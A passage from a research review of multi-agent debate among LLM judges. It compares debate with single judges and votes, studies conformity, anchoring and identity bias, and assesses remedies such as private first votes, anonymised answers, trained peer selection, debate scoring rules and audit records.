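| Qwen3-30B, hard | 0.649 | 0.413 | 0.518 |

Feng and colleagues compared debate with figures that match those of the judge that gives only a verdict. By that comparison, debate made the smaller model less consistent on both sets but made the larger one more consistent on hard answers. A judge that explains its verdict is a fairer comparison because the debaters wrote out their arguments, and debate did worse than that judge in all four cases.

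Inconsistency also limits accuracy. Two conflicting verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so an instability of 0.651 means at least 32% of the verdicts were wrong. People were inconsistent too, with an instability of 0.332 on hard answers when different people judged the two orders.

Panels of three different models did slightly better than their best member when the models judged separately and the researchers combined their results. On hard answers, instability fell from 0.250 to 0.245 for a panel of strong models and from 0.415 to 0.400 for a weaker panel. Each debate used copies of one model, so the mix of models could explain part of the difference between panels and debates.

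In an appendix, Feng and colleagues suggest that anchoring may be one reason debate did badly. They include a debate about tektites, glassy stones that form when a meteorite strikes. The first agent rejects an answer because it links tektites to the Chicxulub impact, although the link is real. The other two agents agree with it, and the debate ends on the wrong verdict.

The transcript is consistent with anchoring but doesn't show that anchoring caused the mistake, because all three agents ran on the same model and the second and third might have made the same mistake alone. Debate also did worse than the baseline when the agents answered simultaneously, so the first speaker's influence can't be the only reason for the worse results.

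Changing standards may be another cause. When a single judge wrote its criteria once for each question and reused them for every pair, its instability fell by 16.1%. A debate may increase instability by introducing new criteria for each pair.

### Does a critic make a judge more biased?

Ma and colleagues studied four changes to the prompt in their judge-and-critic design: swapping the two answers, lengthening one without improving it, adding a line saying that most people preferred one, and asking for reasoning about the task before the evaluation. Their consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a change. Asking for reasoning first isn't clearly a test of bias, since it could correct a bad verdict.

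They tested nine pairings of judge and critic on 919 pairs of answers from two datasets. Consistency fell after the first exchange in all 72 combinations of pairing, prompt change and dataset. The table shows what happened on one dataset, MT-Bench, when the answers swapped places and the judge and critic ran on the same model:

| Model | Before the debate | After one exchange | After three exchanges |
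|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 |

Most of the damage came in the first exchange, and later exchanges usually neither repaired it nor added much to it. Llama was an exception and lost more after the first exchange than during it.

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but the critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree with whichever answer the judge chose. If the judge sometimes changes its answer in response, some of its verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to order or length, and its consistency will fall even if its biases don't grow.

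A simple calculation shows how few flips this would take. Let *c* be the judge's consistency before the debate, and let each verdict flip at random with probability *f*. With two possible verdicts,

new consistency = c[(1 − f)² + f²] + 2(1 − c)f(1 − f)

The first part covers verdicts that matched and still match, because neither or both flipped. The second covers those that differed and now match, because exactly one flipped. With *c* at 0.772, an *f* of about 7.6% gives a new consistency of 0.696. Randomly flipping about one verdict in 13 would therefore be enough to explain the whole drop in the first row of the table.

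To tell noise from bias, an experimenter would need to repeat each debate with the same prompt and check how the verdicts change. If a bias towards length is growing, more verdicts should switch to the longer answer than away from it. Okawa's experiment gives clearer evidence of growing bias, because it measured how strongly the judges favoured answers from their own model.

The meta-judge, which reads separate judgements without debating, was more stable. Its consistency was usually within about 2% of a single judge's, and it sometimes improved when the answers swapped places. When GPT-4o mini wrote its own conclusion after reading four models' judgements, its consistency on the second dataset rose from 0.793 to 0.854. Pools of only two judgements did worse than a single judge. The debate and meta-judge setups also differ in more than whether the models exchange arguments, because no model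 in the meta-judge's pool was told to object.

Ma and colleagues then tried a critic with no position bias of its own. They applied PINE, a method that changes how a model processes the order of its input, to an older model, Qwen1.5-32B. With this critic, GPT-4o mini's consistency rose over three exchanges from 0.793 to 0.831 on MT-Bench and to 0.815 on the other dataset. Llama's rose slightly on MT-Bench, from 0.814 to 0.821, but fell from 0.823 to 0.788 on the other.

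Adding a critic therefore does not always cause a large drop. The new critic's lack of position bias may not be the only reason, because it was also a different model and may have objected less forcefully or less often. Adding that model to a meta-judge's pool made little difference.

### Do visible scores pull judges away from human ratings?

Kapetanovic and colleagues showed that a low prior score can lower a single judge's score. If peers' scores have the same effect in a debate, hiding them should help. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries that humans had scored from 1 to 5.

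Two copies of one model debated each other. In the main version, the researchers told one copy to be strict and the other to be lenient. The copies scored a text separately, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own scores four times. The verdict was the average of their last scores. In other versions, both judges were neutral, or each judge saw the other's message with all the numbers hidden.

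The table gives averages over six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human scores, which gives large mistakes extra weight:

| Procedure | Essays, error | Essays, rank correlation | Summaries, error | Summaries, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
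| Two neutral judges debating | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges debating | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| The same debate with numbers hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

Hiding peer scores worsened average agreement with humans on both tasks. It also widened the final gap between the two judges, from 0.18 to 0.39 points on essays. Two of the six models had slightly lower errors on essays with the scores hidden. Overall, the results show that visible peer scores were not the main cause of the loss in this design.

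The test doesn't rule out anchoring on a peer's arguments, which stayed visible. A judge can often infer the peer's score from them, because the marking scale describes a 2 as having major flaws and a 4 as having minor weaknesses. The judges could still see their own earlier scores. The researchers also hid every number in the written reasons, which may have removed useful evidence, such as a wrong figure in a summary.

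The debate's average essay score was 2.90 when the peer's numbers were visible and 2.77 without them. The human average was 3.49, so the lenient judge's numbers probably kept the verdict from falling even further below it. An anchor can improve a verdict if it happens to pull the score toward the human average.

Role instructions explain most of the rise in error. On essays, the strict judge alone gave an average score of 2.73, and a lenient judge alone gave about 3.57. Their debates ended at 2.90, below the midpoint of 3.15, so the strict judge influenced the result more than the lenient one did. The lenient judge alone had a lower error than the ordinary single judge on both tasks, partly because the human scores were high, but it ranked the texts less well.

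Strictness alone barely changed how well a judge ranked the essays, because it mostly lowered every score. Two neutral judges ranked the essays noticeably worse after debating, and this decline accounts for about two thirds of the loss in ranking quality when a strict judge debated a lenient one. For summaries, it accounts for only about a fifth. So removing the strict and lenient roles doesn't solve most of the problem if the purpose is to find the better essay.

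The exchange may not have caused that loss either. The two neutral judges used the same model and prompt at a temperature of 0, so their opening scores were probably almost identical. Their debate may have been more like one judge rereading its own opinion. For Qwen3.5-27B, the neutral debate agreed with humans better than the single judge did on both tasks and both measures.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) used matched controls to study why a panel of judges becomes more unanimous during a debate. Having the judges reconsider their verdicts alone produced 79.6% of the increase in unanimity. Also showing them their peers' verdicts, without the arguments, raised that share to 91.5%. The full debate accounted for only the remaining 4.3 percentage points of unanimity.

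### Does debate beat a vote?

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence more favourable to debate. Seven copies of a model answered separately, then read the debate so far and answered again, for up to ten rounds. The debate stopped early if all seven agreed, and otherwise ended with a majority vote. The baseline was a vote among the same number of copies that never debated.

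The researchers used six tests, including LLMBar and JudgeBench, where the judge has to choose the better of two answers. Debate beat the vote in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and test, tied in one and lost in six:

| Model | Tests | Debate did better | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 6 | +2.1 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 5 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 2 | −1.0 |
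| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 2 | −1.5 |

The average gain over all 22 combinations is only 0.3 points. The published error margins for debate and voting overlap in every case except one, a reasoning test on which Llama scored 81.8% with a vote and 74.0% after debate. Overlapping margins don't prove that a difference is due to chance, especially when both methods are tested on the same questions. Gemini improved in all six of its combinations, which suggests that debate may help that model.

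Debate improved all four models' scores on LLMBar, by 2.8 points on average, and Gemini rose from 77.8% to 81.8%. Some of the test's wrong answers are superficially appealing, and discussion may have helped the judges notice their flaws. But a clear right answer isn't enough for debate to help, because debate did worse on some other tests that had one.

Hu and colleagues also proposed a rule for ending debates sooner:

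1. After each round, count how many of the seven judges are right on each question.
2. Fit a curve to the distribution of judges' accuracy across all the questions.
3. Measure the largest gap between the cumulative versions of this curve and the previous round's.
4. Stop once the gap has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

This rule ended debates after two to eight rounds, depending on the model and test, and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with the full ten rounds. It never raised accuracy, so its benefit is fewer rounds. The rule also requires knowing which judges are right, so a developer could use it on a labelled set of questions to choose a number of rounds, but couldn't apply it directly to questions without known answers.

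On JudgeBench, the number of judges who were right varied widely between groups at first, but by the second round most groups had nearly all seven judges right or nearly all seven wrong. The paper's proof that debate beats a vote assumes that at least one judge starts with the right reasoning and that the judges' answers are independent once they share an interpretation of the task. Copies of one model can easily break the second assumption, and the six losses show that debate doesn't always beat a vote in practice.

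A vote can also be a weak baseline. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had language models predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. A panel's 16 votes were equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing model families under one prompt didn't make judges' errors independent. A debate that beats a vote among similar judges is therefore not necessarily highly reliable.

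Debate can also change which mistakes a panel makes. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models judged other models' written reasoning and then joined a moderated discussion. With frontier models as jurors, the discussion missed slightly more than pooling every juror's claims did, but a larger share of what it reported was right. That could be a good tradeoff when false alarms do a lot of harm.

### Which part of the exchange helps?

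In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked the agents in a multi-agent system to judge which part of their own system had caused a failure, adding interaction one step at a time. The baseline was a single model that read the whole record.

One set of cases contained 121 failures on general tasks. The other two came from a simulated rehabilitation clinic and a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, where the researchers planted the faults. The agents voted privately under four conditions:

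- after reading their own part of the record
- after also writing their own assessment of what went wrong
- after also reading a summary of everyone's assessments
- after also questioning one another

The table shows how often the result was exactly right, averaged over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B:

| Procedure | General tasks | Clinic | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single evaluator | 35.8% | 20.7% | 42.5% |
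| Vote from the record | 54.0% | 34.0% | 62.4% |
| Vote after own assessment | 51.0% | 46.9% | 78.4% |
| Vote after reading all assessments | 51.2% | 44.9% | 41.5% |
| Vote after questioning peers | 54.0% | 30.0% | 54.9% |

Independent assessment followed by a vote beat the single evaluator in all nine combinations of model and task. The full procedure, which includes discussion, beat the single evaluator in eight of the nine. But it was on average 12.5 points less accurate than the vote, so its advantage over a single evaluator is not good evidence for discussion.

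In the trading cases, the agents wrote their assessments once and then voted both with and without seeing their peers' assessments, so the 37-point drop probably came from the shared summary alone.

The drop began with a harmless oddity in the trading data, where one feed contained financial results from after the simulated date. Most agents mentioned this, but they usually still named the planted fault when they voted separately. Many added the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that used this feed, to their votes after reading that their peers suspected it.

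Many of these votes still included the real culprit, but the innocent analyst now had at least as much support. With DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B, reading the assessments changed the verdict from right to wrong in about half of all trading cases and never from wrong to right. The share of unanimous votes rose from zero to 55% for DeepSeek and 43% for GPT-OSS 120B.

The shared summary may have made this worse by listing every component that more than one agent had flagged, which drew attention to popular suspects. The ballot may have added to the problem because it let agents accuse several components, although each trading case had only one planted fault. An agent could therefore add its peers' suspect without giving up its own, which it couldn't do in a debate that requires each agent to choose one answer.

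Questioning peers made the votes more varied again but didn't restore their accuracy. In the trading cases, it also used four to six times as many tokens as independent assessment and voting, which itself cost 5 to 23 times as much as the single evaluator in the two simulations. Several independent external evaluators might have done as well for the same money, but the experiment didn't include them.

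### Why do the studies disagree?

The studies measure different things and compare debate with different alternatives:

| Study | Task | Models | Compared with | Measure | Result of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Comparing answers, rating replies | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Single judge | Agreement with humans | Small average gains |
| Feng and colleagues | Comparing answers | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B | Single judge | Consistency | Worse than a judge that explains its verdict |
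| Ma and colleagues | Comparing answers | Four models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 | The same judge before the debate | Consistency after prompt changes | Worse with ordinary critics |
| Song and colleagues | Scoring essays and summaries | Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5-27B | Single judge | Agreement with human scores | Worse on average |
| Hu and colleagues | Comparing answers, other tests with right answers | Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller Gemma, Qwen and Llama models | Vote among seven copies | Accuracy | Average gain of 0.3 points |
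| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Finding the cause of a failure | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Vote after independent assessment | Accuracy | Average loss of 12.5 points |

Only the last two studies compare interaction with a vote among the same number of separate judges, and they reach different results. The agents in the trading firm shared a conspicuous false lead, which made discussion unusually likely to do harm. The copies of Gemini, which chose between two answers, may have had more to gain from each other's reasons.

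Instructing a critic to disagree or a judge to be strict also biases the verdict in a particular direction, regardless of the text being judged. Some of the losses in consistency and agreement with humans therefore come from these instructions, and a debate without them could do better on both.

The age of the models probably doesn't explain all the negative results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came out in September 2026, much later than most of the other models here, and its accuracy in the trading cases fell from 85.3% to 36.3% when its agents read one another's assessments.

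## Which changes to the procedure reduce the problem?

A designer can change a debate at several steps: when the agents first answer, what they then read, how the prompt tells them to respond, and how the program turns their answers into a verdict. A good remedy reduces harmful adoption without reducing beneficial adoption. This is hard to achieve. Hao and colleagues told the agents most likely to switch that they should change their answers only for a concrete reason, and this suppressed good and bad changes alike.

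### Collecting first answers privately

The simplest change is to have every judge answer before it reads anyone else's opinion. Simultaneous debates already do this, and a designer can add a private vote before the first turn of a round-robin.

In this example with invented numbers, essay B is better, but the first judge puts A three points ahead. Each of the other four judges, working alone, would put B one point ahead. During a debate, every judge moves halfway from its own view to the average of the opinions it has read.

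| Judge | Vote alone | Open round-robin, one turn each | Private first votes, then one exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A by 3 | A by 3 | A by 1 |
| Second | B by 1 | A by 1 | B by 0.5 |
| Third | B by 1 | A by 0.5 | B by 0.5 |
| Fourth | B by 1 | A by 0.25 | B by 0.5 |
| Fifth | B by 1 | A by 0.09 | B by 0.5 |
| Verdict | B, four to one | A, five to none | B, four to one |

In the round-robin, the second judge reads only the first judge's opinion and ends up preferring A. The third then reads two opinions for A, and the remaining judges end up preferring A in the same way. More rounds of averaging can't restore a preference for B, because every stated opinion now favours A. If the judges first vote privately, each of the other four reads three opinions for B and one for A, and stays with B. After two more exchanges, the first judge would also prefer B.

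The exchange doesn't improve the verdict here, since the vote alone already picks B and takes less computation. These judges only average numbers. If one of them pointed out the wrong traffic figure and the others checked it, a debate could lead the panel to B even if most judges had started with A, whereas a vote would pick A.

Private votes also don't help when most judges make the same mistake. If A is the better essay and the numbers stay the same, the open round-robin reaches the right verdict, but only because the one judge who was right happened to speak first.

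### Debating only when the first answers differ

Private first answers also show whether there is anything to debate. In the GPT-4o experiment by Hao and colleagues, the five agents disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions, and only those questions went on to a second stage. The table shows accuracy and cost over all 4,900:

| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
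| Vote on five first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after agents reconsider alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after agents read peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after agents read peers' reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Reading peers' reasoning used about 16,600 tokens for each question that the agents debated. If the other questions had needed as many, debating every question would have used about 20,000 tokens per question instead of 7,019.

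The experiment had no condition in which the agents debated every question, so it shows the saving from skipping unanimous questions but not the effect on accuracy. Skipping them stops agents from talking one another out of a right answer, but it also keeps any wrong answer they share. Mixing models makes agreement on a wrong answer less likely but doesn't prevent it, as Kohli's results with nine models show.

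### Hiding who gave which answer

An ordinary debate prompt labels one answer as the agent's own and the rest as its peers'. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) removed these labels and shuffled the answers. The agent still reads all the reasoning but can't tell which part it wrote. Hiding peers' scores, by contrast, removes information about the essays, and in the experiment described earlier it made judges agree less with human raters.

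The paper extends the urn model that the same researchers used to compare debating with voting. In the original model, an agent adds one ball to its urn for every answer it reads. Now it adds *w*(self) balls for its own last answer and *w*(peer) balls for its peer's. If the two answers differ, then after the update:

chance of adopting the peer's answer = (old balls for the peer's answer + *w*(peer)) / all balls

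chance of keeping its own answer = (old balls for its own answer + *w*(self)) / all balls

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap between following and staying:

gap = [(old balls for the peer's answer − old balls for its own) + (*w*(peer) − *w*(self))] / all balls

The difference in old balls reflects what the agent believes about the question, while the difference in weights depends only on who gave the answer and should disappear when the labels are removed. The *identity bias coefficient* is the gap with labels minus the gap without them. A positive value means the agent gives extra weight to an answer because it comes from a peer, and a negative value means it gives extra weight to its own.

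Suppose an agent has three balls for its own answer and two for its peer's, and the labels lead it to add one ball for its own and three for the peer's. It then adopts the peer's answer with probability 5/9 and keeps its own with probability 4/9. Without labels, it adds two balls for each answer, so it adopts the peer's with probability 4/9 and keeps its own with probability 5/9. The probability of adopting minus the probability of keeping is 1/9 with labels and −1/9 without them, so the coefficient is 1/9 − (−1/9) = 2/9, or about 0.22.

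In the main experiment, five copies of a model debated and each copy saw one peer. The table shows what agents did on 272 medical questions when their peer had given a different answer:

| Model | With labels: adopted peer's answer | With labels: kept own | Without labels: adopted peer's answer | Without labels: kept own | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.584 |
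| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% | 0.408 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% | 0.307 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% | 0.200 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% | −0.015 |

Over four tests, the coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. Mistral accounts for both exceptions.

If two copies of one model disagree and neither can recognise its own answer, each should choose its own answer as often as its peer's on average, however well or badly it reasons. The near-even split without labels therefore doesn't show that the agents weighed the arguments better.

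Comparing harmful with beneficial adoption is a better test of removing the labels. For Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, removing them cut the rate of harmful adoption by 64.3% and that of beneficial adoption by 14.9%. Harmful adoption also fell by the larger proportion in most other combinations of model and question set. Anonymity therefore prevents some useful corrections, but usually a smaller proportion of them than of harmful adoptions.

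Even so, accuracy barely changed in the three models for which Choi and colleagues report it. Their theory predicts this. Their urn model gives a peer's answer the same extra weight whether it is right or wrong, so removing the labels can't raise average accuracy. The uneven drop for Qwen suggests that some agents did benefit, but this changes a verdict only when it changes the majority answer.

Removing labels could also hide which agent is the expert. To test this, the researchers told some copies of Qwen2.5 7B to act as doctors and others to act as general assistants. Without labels, agents adopted answers from either role a third less often. But the two roles were about equally accurate, so removing the labels hid no real expertise.

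It is unclear how much anonymity helps in larger debates. The coefficient rose in the second round, so removing labels may matter more as a debate goes on. But for Qwen2.5 7B, the coefficient was smaller with four dissenting peers than with one, although the paper's main text says more peers can compound the bias.

### Choosing who reads whom

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a program to decide after each round which agents should read one another's answers. In the main experiment, three copies of Qwen3-8B debated, each with instructions for a different style of reasoning. The program works in four steps:

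1. It uses a text-comparison model to rate how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are, from 0 to 1, and averages the two ratings.
2. It turns each agent's similarity ratings into a weight for each peer and a remaining share for uncertainty.
3. A small neural network decides, for every agent and peer, whether the agent reads that peer's answer.
4. Another small network sets how random each agent's next answer will be.

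In the second step, each peer's weight is its similarity rating divided by a total, which is the number of agents plus the sum of the ratings. With three agents and ratings of 0.9 and 0.5, the total is 4.4, so the weights are 0.9/4.4 = 0.20 and 0.5/4.4 = 0.11, which leaves 3/4.4 = 0.68 for uncertainty.

These numbers measure how much the agents agree, so uncertainty is lowest when they all write the same thing, even if it is wrong. The networks learn from questions with known answers and receive a reward when a debate ends correctly. They can learn when isolating a lone dissenter tends to lead to a correct answer, but they can't recognise a sound argument.

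To measure harmful adoption, Wu and colleagues counted how often a minority agent with the right answer switched to a wrong majority's answer in the next round. For beneficial adoption, they counted how often a minority agent with a wrong answer switched to a right majority's:

| Test | Harmful, ordinary debate | Harmful, chosen peers | Beneficial, ordinary debate | Beneficial, chosen peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
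| School mathematics | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| School science | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| Common misconceptions | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

Harmful adoption fell and beneficial adoption rose on all four tests. The verdicts also became more accurate, averaging 72.3% over four mathematics tests, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for a vote on the first answers. On four tests of other subjects, the average was 73.7%, compared with 65.5% for ordinary debate and 68.2% for the vote. The method used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate, but about two and a half times as many as the vote.

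Peers may not have caused some of the beneficial changes. The experiment had no control condition without peers, and the program prompted isolated agents to find their least certain step and work it out again. An agent that found its own mistake this way would be counted as corrected by the majority. The rates of harmful changes for school mathematics and science must also be based on few cases, because the agents got at least 90% of those questions right.

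As another possible remedy, the prompt for agents that do read peers tells them, "BEFORE reading peers, rederive the key steps independently." The prompt then tells them to consider an objection only if it identifies a specific wrong number, formula or fact. But a language model receives the whole prompt at once, so the peers' answers can already influence the re-derivation. A program could enforce the order by calling the agent twice, first without the peers' answers and then with them.

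Wu and colleagues didn't test the instruction separately, so it may account for part of the gain over ordinary debate. When they removed other parts of the method one at a time, removing the trained choice of peers reduced accuracy the most.

The method also outperformed ordinary debate with stronger models. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it raised average accuracy on three difficult mathematics tests from 49.3% to 62.6%. It works best when the training questions resemble the test questions. On common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini scored 83.5% after the program had trained on questions from other subjects, but 76.0% after it had trained on mathematics. Ordinary debate scored 72.0%.

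### Encouraging dissent

A devil's advocate argues against the group's view to stop it from agreeing too easily. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by adding a participant whose answer differed from the others'. Models then conformed less, especially Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which had been among the most susceptible. This worked even when the advocate's answer was wrong, and on opinion questions as well as factual ones, which suggests that breaking the group's unanimity matters more than supplying the right answer.

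Resisting a majority helps only when the majority is wrong, so a designer who adds an advocate would also need to measure how often it leads agents to reject a correct majority. When agents judge text, an advocate could also make verdicts less consistent, as critics told to disagree did in the judge-and-critic experiments described earlier, although a critic without position bias did less damage.

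The prompt can also instruct every agent to resist its peers' influence. In *Free-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn agents that malicious participants may be spreading wrong answers. Each agent has to identify specific errors in its peers' reasoning and look for similar errors in its own. It may not cite the majority as a reason, and it must keep its answer if it can't determine whether the others are right.

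With an ordinary majority vote, this prompt made little difference on average. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 55.7% after one exchange, and in a separate set of results it fell from 62.7% to 62.5% after two exchanges. These averages combine gains on some problems with losses on others. After two exchanges, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.0% on one set of school mathematics problems but fell from 58.75% to 53.75% on a harder set. Each set had only 80 questions, so the differences are six and four questions. Cui and colleagues report that weaker models became rigid on the harder problems and failed to switch to correct reasoning, so the prompt seems to block useful correction too.

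### Scoring the whole debate

Cui and colleagues also replaced the final vote with a score for every answer that appears during the debate. After *k* exchanges, each agent changes the scores as follows:

- Its first answer, when *k* is 0, earns 20 points.
- If it keeps its answer in a later round, that answer earns another 20/(*k* + 1) points.
- If it switches, the old answer loses 25/(*k* + 1) points and the new one earns 30/(*k* + 1).

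The answer with the most points wins. Later rounds count for less because agents have had more chances to influence one another.

Suppose four of five judges first choose Essay B, and two of them switch to A after one exchange. A wins the last-round vote three to two, but B wins on points, with 80 − 25 + 20 = 75 to A's 20 + 30 + 10 = 60. The rule can therefore protect a strong early majority, but it doesn't protect a narrow one. If B starts with a lead of three to two and one judge switches to A, A wins both the vote and the score, by 75 points to 67.5.

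The rule treats a switch as a sign that an agent has found a better answer. This is reasonable only if agents usually switch for good reasons. When they switch to conform to a wrong answer, the rule gives that answer more points.

The table compares the two prompts and the two ways of reaching a verdict. The averages cover eight tests for one exchange and six for two, so they are comparable only within a column:

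| Prompt | Verdict | One exchange | Two exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Last-round vote | 54.1% | 62.7% |
| Resist the majority | Last-round vote | 55.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary | Score | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Resist the majority | Score | 64.4% | 70.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the score. The choice of agents may have helped, because each team combined Qwen1.5 7B with a much stronger model, Qwen2.5 72B or DeepSeek-V3. If the weaker model tends to adopt the stronger one's answers, a change of answer is good evidence that the new answer is right. Most teams also had four members, so votes could end in a tie that the score would break. A panel of five copies of the same model would have neither advantage.

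The score doesn't affect what agents read or write, so it can't stop them from correcting one another. But the paper compares it only with votes held after a debate, and a vote on the first answers might have worked just as well.

### Overruling a majority

A program can also keep the majority vote but learn when to overrule it, as in Minority Sentinel, by He and colleagues. In their debates, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered privately. In each of two later rounds, they had to state whether they had changed their answer and why. When the agents split two to one, the lone dissenter was right about a quarter of the time.

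For every split, the program extracts 22 features from the debate record. Ten describe how the agents argued, including whether the dissenter brought new arguments and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received. Four describe the pattern of votes. GPT-4o supplies the other eight by reading the debate and rating the reasoning. A classifier built from decision trees then estimates the probability that the dissenter is right, and the program overrules the majority if that probability exceeds a threshold.

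The table shows how this and other rules changed accuracy over all 1,754 questions, which was 74.3% with a majority vote:

| Rule for two-to-one splits | Successful reversals | Mistaken reversals | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |
| Simpler statistical model, same features | 24 | 12 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
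| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |

GPT-4o found more of the dissenters who were right, but it overruled the majority far too often. He et al. think this is because it shares the debaters' blind spots. Another possible reason is that they tuned Minority Sentinel's thresholds on questions with known answers but did nothing similar for GPT-4o.

The tuning also makes the gain of 1.7 points look larger than it would be on new questions. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each of the six tests, from 0.60 to 0.94, using the same predictions they then used to report the results. One test had only 33 splits. The best single threshold for all six tests gave a gain of 1.1 points, but they also chose that threshold after seeing the results. Repeating the training with 20 random seeds gave a gain every time, but always on the same questions.

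Minority Sentinel acts only after the debate, so it can't stop agents from usefully correcting each other. It also can't recover a right answer that every agent has abandoned. The baseline is the vote after the debate, so the results don't show whether the method beats a vote on the agents' private first answers.

The most useful features were the numbers of endorsements each side received. Without GPT-4o's ratings, the gain fell only from 1.7 to 1.4 points. A record of who agreed with whom therefore gives some indication of when to distrust a majority.

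### A record for auditing a verdict

Anyone who relies on a debated verdict should be able to see how the panel reached it. For each debate, the program should save:

- every judge's private first answer, score and reasons, along with its model, prompt and temperature
- the speaking order, and which messages each judge's prompt contained and in what order
- every change of answer, with the round, the reason the judge gave, and the peers that already held the new answer
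- the results of a no-peer control that uses the same instructions

The designer should also fix the rule for the verdict in advance.

An auditor can check whether a specific reason for changing an answer, such as "the traffic figure contradicts the source", is true, but "the other judges make good points" is too vague to check. Even a true reason doesn't show why the judge changed its answer. As described earlier, the models that Hu and Qu tested rarely mentioned the text that had influenced them.

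Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the program should repeat the control call several times or compare rates over many debates. This needn't cost much. When Hao and colleagues had each agent reconsider the disputed questions on its own, this added 28% to the cost of the first vote.

Their results show what such a record can reveal. They sorted their 5,200 cases by comparing each agent's answers with and without peers:

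| What the agent did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed its answer when it reconsidered alone | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's after seeing peers' answers | 18.5% |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after reading peers' reasoning | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 32.4% |

An auditor who knows the right answers to a sample of questions can also use the record to check whether the changes helped. A change that follows an argument does not necessarily improve the answer. Of the 487 agents that changed their answers only after reading their peers' reasoning, 166 switched from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right.

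Here is an invented record for the open round-robin in the essay illustration, in this case with a private vote beforehand that didn't count towards the verdict and that the judges never saw:

| Judge | Private first answer | Answer in the debate | Reason given | Usual answer when reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | A has a better command of the evidence | A |
| Second | B | A | The first judge is right about the evidence | B |
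| Third | B | A | A is stronger overall | B |
| Fourth | B | A | The other judges make good points | B |
| Fifth | B | A | A is more persuasive | A |

All five judges voted for A in the end, but four of them first chose B. Three of those four usually stay with B when they reconsider alone, so their peers probably caused the change. The other one might have switched anyway. None of the reasons identifies a mistake in B or mentions the traffic figure, so an auditor should check that figure before accepting the verdict.
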